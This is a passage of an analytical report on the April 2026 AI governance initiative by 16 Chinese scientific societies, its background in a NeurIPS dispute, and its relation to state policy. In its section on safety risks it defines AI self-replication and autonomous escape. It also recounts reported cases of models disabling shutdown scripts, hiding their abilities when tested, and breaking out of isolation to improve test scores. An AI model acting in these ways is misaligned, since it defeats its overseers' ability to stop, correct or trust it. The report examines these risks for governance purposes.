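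This left Chinese researchers to guess, before the 6 May deadline for full papers, what their institutions expected. One told The Wire China that the decision was difficult, partly because co-authors in different regions and companies faced different constraints. A former NeurIPS area chair said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. These two anonymous accounts can't show how common the fear was, but they suggest that CAST's stance could deter people who weren't seeking its money.

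The dispute also strengthened the case for Chinese alternatives. The same area chair said that in April CAST and other national bodies had approached the organisers of domestic AI conferences to discuss how to make the conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote online that China needed a healthier and more equal system of academic evaluation and could not always depend on rules made by others.

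Chinese researchers did take part in the conference, which opened in Sydney on 6 December with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. Liu Tie-Yan, head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, was on the programme for an invited talk on 8 December. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he was the first scholar at a mainland university or research institute invited to give such a talk at the main venue. NetEase's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) reported on 7 December that the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data had contributed to one of the runner-up papers for the best-paper award.

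One speaker and one prize-winning paper show only that the boycott was incomplete. Judging its effect would require comparing the number of papers from mainland institutions with the number in 2025, and no such count seems to have appeared by the opening week. A fall would still be hard to attribute to the societies, because visa problems also keep Chinese researchers away from foreign conferences, as they did at IJCAI in Germany that August.

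## The joint initiative on AI governance of April 2026

On 13 April 2026, three weeks after NeurIPS published its sanctions rule, 16 scientific bodies issued a joint statement on global AI governance. CAST organised the drafting, and CCF, CAA and CIE were among the signatories. The statement's five parts cover benefit, safety, fairness, exchange and public communication. Most notably for AI safety, it lists loss of control, self-replication and autonomous escape among the risks that deserve researchers' attention.

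### The signatories

CAST's announcement named only CAAI and gave the number of other signatories. A Chinese association of youth science educators, which did not sign, reposted the announcement the same day with the full Chinese and English texts. A digital-economy federation in Hangzhou listed all the signatories in a footnote to its own repost. Thirteen are national societies: CCF, CAA, CIE, CAAI and the societies for communications, cryptology, image and graphics, command and control, instruments, simulation, engineering graphics, science policy and the editing of scientific journals.

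CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* credits the science-policy society with coordinating the work. This fits CAST's account if CAST commissioned the text and the society managed the drafting. No society is known to have put the text to a vote of its council or members.

The other three signatories have international names: the International Society for Digital Earth, the World Robot Cooperation Organization and the International Coalition of Intelligent Manufacturing. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) describes all 16 signatories as affiliated with CAST, but the connection is less clear for these three. CAST's 2023 membership rules require a national society to have 3,000 individual members and have no separate category for international organisations. Tang Zhexiao's *Registration Guide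 for Int'l Science Organizations* (2026) explains that an international scientific body registering with the Ministry of Civil Affairs needs a supervising authority. CAST could fill that role, but it is uncertain whether it does so for any of the three.

All three have strong Chinese roots:

- The digital earth society began in Beijing in 2006, and its main sponsor is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to AIRCAS, one of the academy's institutes. Its statutes, in ISDE's *Our Mission*, record that it is registered in China. A committee of its Chinese branch takes professional guidance from CAST, which doesn't establish that the society itself does.
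- CIE started the robot organisation with 34 other institutions, including an Israeli robotics association, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2024).
- An alliance of CAST member societies, among them CIE, CAA and CAAI, founded the manufacturing coalition together with 85 bodies from 17 countries, according to the coalition's own profile on ICIM.

CIE signed in its own name and also helped found two of the other signatories. The foreign members of these bodies make the list look more international, but they are not known to have endorsed the statement themselves.

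The official English title, "Initiative of the Global Science and Technology Society on AI Governance", strengthens that impression because it suggests that a single worldwide society wrote the text. In the Chinese title, "global" describes AI governance, and the authors are "science and technology societies".

### Benefit, fairness, exchange and public communication

On benefit, the signatories ask researchers to make human well-being the guiding principle of AI research, do work with practical uses, and collect replicable examples of AI helping people. They also ask researchers to respect each country's history, culture, social system and path of development. This last request does more to protect governments from outside criticism than to guide research.

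In the initiative, fairness mostly means fairness between countries. The signatories say every country should be able to take part in AI research and governance on equal terms and make policies that suit its own conditions. They also say societies should help developing countries through joint research, joint training and shared platforms. They oppose "technological hegemony", "academic barriers", exclusive "small circles" and unreasonable monopolies. They name no country or conference, though Xinhua ended its report with a paragraph on the NeurIPS boycott. The initiative does not mention discrimination by algorithms against particular groups of people, which many computer scientists study.

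In the part on exchange, the signatories say societies should connect researchers with governments and international organisations and help turn academic consensus into policy. Societies should also take part in work on AI risks, ethical norms and the mutual recognition of standards, under which one country accepts another's standards. Finally, they should help advance the creation of an international AI governance institution within the United Nations framework, which is the closest the signatories come to asking governments for something specific.

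The societies could most easily carry out the public communication part themselves, since they already publish journals and run popular-science events. They want the public to understand the technology's progress and risks, journals to check papers more strictly for ethical problems, and researchers to share results openly as far as intellectual property and data security allow. Open sharing and stricter ethical checks can conflict. For example, openness favours publishing a paper on how to remove a model's safeguards, but an ethical check may not. The statement contains no rule for deciding such cases.

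### Human control and the list of risks

The safety part makes *anquan* the "baseline requirement" for AI research and governance. The signatories then distinguish present risks from potential systemic risks, but don't define any of them.

The present risks are the abuse of algorithms, the spread of false information, leaks of private data and "model manipulation". An online shop would abuse an algorithm, for example, if it charged more to customers who were predicted to be unlikely to leave. Model manipulation could mean tampering with a model, perhaps by planting false data in its training material, or using a model to manipulate people. The first reading seems more likely, since false information is already on the list.

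Loss of control, the broadest of the potential systemic risks, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In self-replication, a system copies itself, including its trained weights and the software needed to run them, onto other computers without authorisation. In autonomous escape, a system gets out of the environment its operators confined it to.

Escape and self-copying can happen separately. A model might escape from a test environment and run on an outside server for an hour without copying itself before its operators shut it down. If it had also copied itself to other machines without their owners' knowledge, shutting down the original would leave the copies running. This is presumably why the signatories called these risks systemic.

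The word "potential" soon became out of date for escape, because of the OpenAI incident that reporters cited as background to CAST's July forum.

As remedies, the signatories propose lawful data sources, joint research on safety governance, and systems to assess and monitor risks and give early warning. They also want ethics review throughout the life cycle of AI research. If a university group trained an agent to operate computers, for example, a committee might review the plan at the start, again if tests showed that the agent could copy itself, and again before the group released the weights. The ethics committees under the state's new review measures could conduct these reviews. But the signatories left open the hardest decision a committee would face, which is what result should make it stop the project.

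### Differences between the Chinese and English texts

The Chinese and English versions differ on human control. In the Chinese version, the development of the technology must always stay within the range that humans can control (人类可控范围), while the English wording is "AI always remains under human control". The Chinese wording concerns what people are able to control, and it applies to the direction of development as well as to finished systems. A system that obeys its operators today, but that nobody could stop if it resisted, might satisfy the English wording but not the Chinese. The Chinese text is therefore arguably stricter, although neither version explains how to test for control.

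The translator probably took the English phrase from the government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It matches the official English version of that document word for word, and the Chinese version does refer to AI being "under human control" (人类控制之下).

The official English version translates *anquan* as "security", while the China Daily report by Jiang (2026), *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*, uses "safety". English-speaking researchers usually use "safety" for harm that comes from a system's own behaviour, such as self-replication, and "security" for protection against attackers. The safety part covers both, so either word leaves out some of the meaning, but an English reader who sees only "security" may expect a text about hacking or national defence. Chinese official translators are also inconsistent, translating 安全治理 as "security governance" in the April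 statement but as "safety governance" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee published in September.

The Chinese and English versions also differ in smaller ways. The signatories "oppose" technological hegemony in Chinese but "strictly oppose" it in English, and they want "reasonable" sharing of results in Chinese but "equitable" sharing in English. "False information" in the Chinese becomes "disinformation" in the English, which implies an intention to deceive. The English version also calls for the "normalization" of ethics review, a clumsy way of saying that it should become routine.

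### What came from state policy

Much of the statement repeats the government's initiative of October 2023, which the signatories acknowledge in their preamble. Both texts support human control, "ethics first" and help for developing countries, and both oppose exclusive groups. China was still presenting the 2023 text as its position in November 2025, in a submission to a UN commission (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025). The statement's headings on benefit, safety and fairness also follow, in the same order, a formula of Xi Jinping's that Cui Shuang (2026) quoted in *Science and Technology Daily*.

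In 2023 the government called for AI technologies that are trustworthy and that people can review, monitor and trace. In their April 2026 initiative, the societies applied the same words to academic integrity and the publication of research, and did not repeat the demand about AI technology. They also left out the government's points on explainability, testing by level of risk, discrimination and military AI. The omission of testing is surprising because some of the societies' members know how to do it.

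The initiative's new points since the 2023 text are the three named systemic risks, the complaint about academic barriers, the mutual recognition of standards, and the material on journals and public understanding. These were not necessarily new to Chinese policy. The societies could have taken some of them from the earlier versions of the standards committee's framework, published in 2024 and 2025, or from the government's action plan on global AI governance.

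Some of them reappeared in official texts later in 2026, including the chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published by Xinhua as *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明* (2026), and the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards.

| Point | Government, October 2023 | Societies, April 2026 | Official texts, July and September 2026 |
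|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI stays under human control | Development stays within what humans can control (Chinese text) | AI stays under human control (both texts) |
| Systems acting on their own | No specific risk named | Loss of control, self-replication, autonomous escape | Loss of control; models that break isolation and enter outside systems (framework) |
| Standards | Standards based on broad consensus | Mutual recognition | Mutual recognition between countries (chair's statement) |
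| International body | Support for discussing one within the UN framework | Advance the process of creating one within the UN framework | Support for two UN mechanisms (chair's statement); a role for the World AI Cooperation Organization (framework) |
| Barriers | Against exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | Against "small circles", monopolies and academic barriers | Cut-offs of chips, software and services listed as a risk (framework) |

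This order of events is only weak evidence that the societies influenced the government. The chair's July statement and the framework both call for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, using the same Chinese words in the same order. The April statement has a different list. The framework therefore probably drew on the July statement, or on one of its sources, rather than on the April statement.

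The framework is also far more detailed than the April statement. It grades risks by the setting in which a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is used, and it separates the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users. A box on unexpected behaviour cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, and of others that hid their abilities after detecting that they were being tested. It also describes models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely resembles the OpenAI incident. An engineer could build a risk assessment from this material, whereas the April statement lists the risks that the societies consider serious without explaining how to assess them.

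In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Mao Li (2026) in *Science and Technology Daily*. China had promoted the plan. The organisation is based on an agreement among its founding states, whereas the societies' statement had asked for an international institution within the UN framework.

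### The statement as a commitment

The signatories set no threshold or deadline, assigned no duty to any particular society, and created no body to check progress. They mostly used the verbs "encourage", "promote", "explore" and "strengthen". As a result, nobody could show that CCF had broken a promise if it did nothing about self-replication.

An appeal can be more specific than this even when the groups making it can't enforce it. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* recounts how the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on binding international safeguards by 2026. Anyone can check whether governments met that deadline, even though they could ignore it. The Chinese societies could have made a modest promise that was also easy to check, for instance that from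 2027 their conferences would require an ethics review for any paper on self-replicating agents.

CAST's decisions bind its members, so it could also make the safety part of the appeal a duty by adopting it as a decision. It could then ask each society to cover that part in the annual work report, which the membership rules require by the end of November. CAST is not known to have done either.

Liang Zheng, who directs Tsinghua University's AI governance research centre, supported the statement, telling Xinhua that scientific societies have a responsibility to build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions. CADE also reports his view that governance is falling behind the technology and that differences in countries' capabilities make coordination harder. CADE counts him among the experts involved in the initiative, so he was not an independent commentator.

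His point about consensus is reasonable. Specialists in cryptology, control engineering and communications don't necessarily regard an escaping AI system as a serious problem, but their societies have now signed a text that treats it as one. A young researcher in China who wants to study self-replication can cite the statement in a grant application. It could also help foreign scientists start discussions with Chinese colleagues, since they can begin with risks the Chinese societies have already named. These benefits are plausible, but there is no evidence of them yet.

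The statement does worse by Liang's other two standards. Its main boundary is that technology must stay controllable, but it doesn't explain how to tell when a developer has crossed that boundary. Its solutions are mostly systems that the signatories want to explore. CADE also reports that Cui Yong, another of the experts, asked who is responsible when an AI system makes a decision automatically. The statement doesn't address this concrete problem, which the societies' lawyers and engineers could work on.

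The consensus is also hard to judge, because the societies signed a text that CAST organised and that largely follows government policy. The consensus would be more convincing if the societies had published drafts, objections or votes.

### Since April

None of the 16 signatories is known to have published a plan or progress report on the initiative. When the youth science educators reposted it, they urged science teachers to put it into practice, but no results of that appeal are known.

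Several later statements address some of the same topics, though none is known to be a follow-up. In August, CIE and the World Robot Cooperation Organization, with 268 institutions and companies, released another initiative on developing intelligent robots, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). In October, an International Science Council meeting in Beijing produced the Beijing Science Declaration, which China News Service described as a call for responsible AI.

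On 7 November, the China Science Writers Association issued its own appeal, on the use of AI in popular science. The association asks writers to check scientific accuracy at every stage, take responsibility for the content, and disclose how and how much they used AI, according to Gao Yali (2026) in *China Science Daily*. The appeal is voluntary too, but an editor can check whether an article carries the disclosure.
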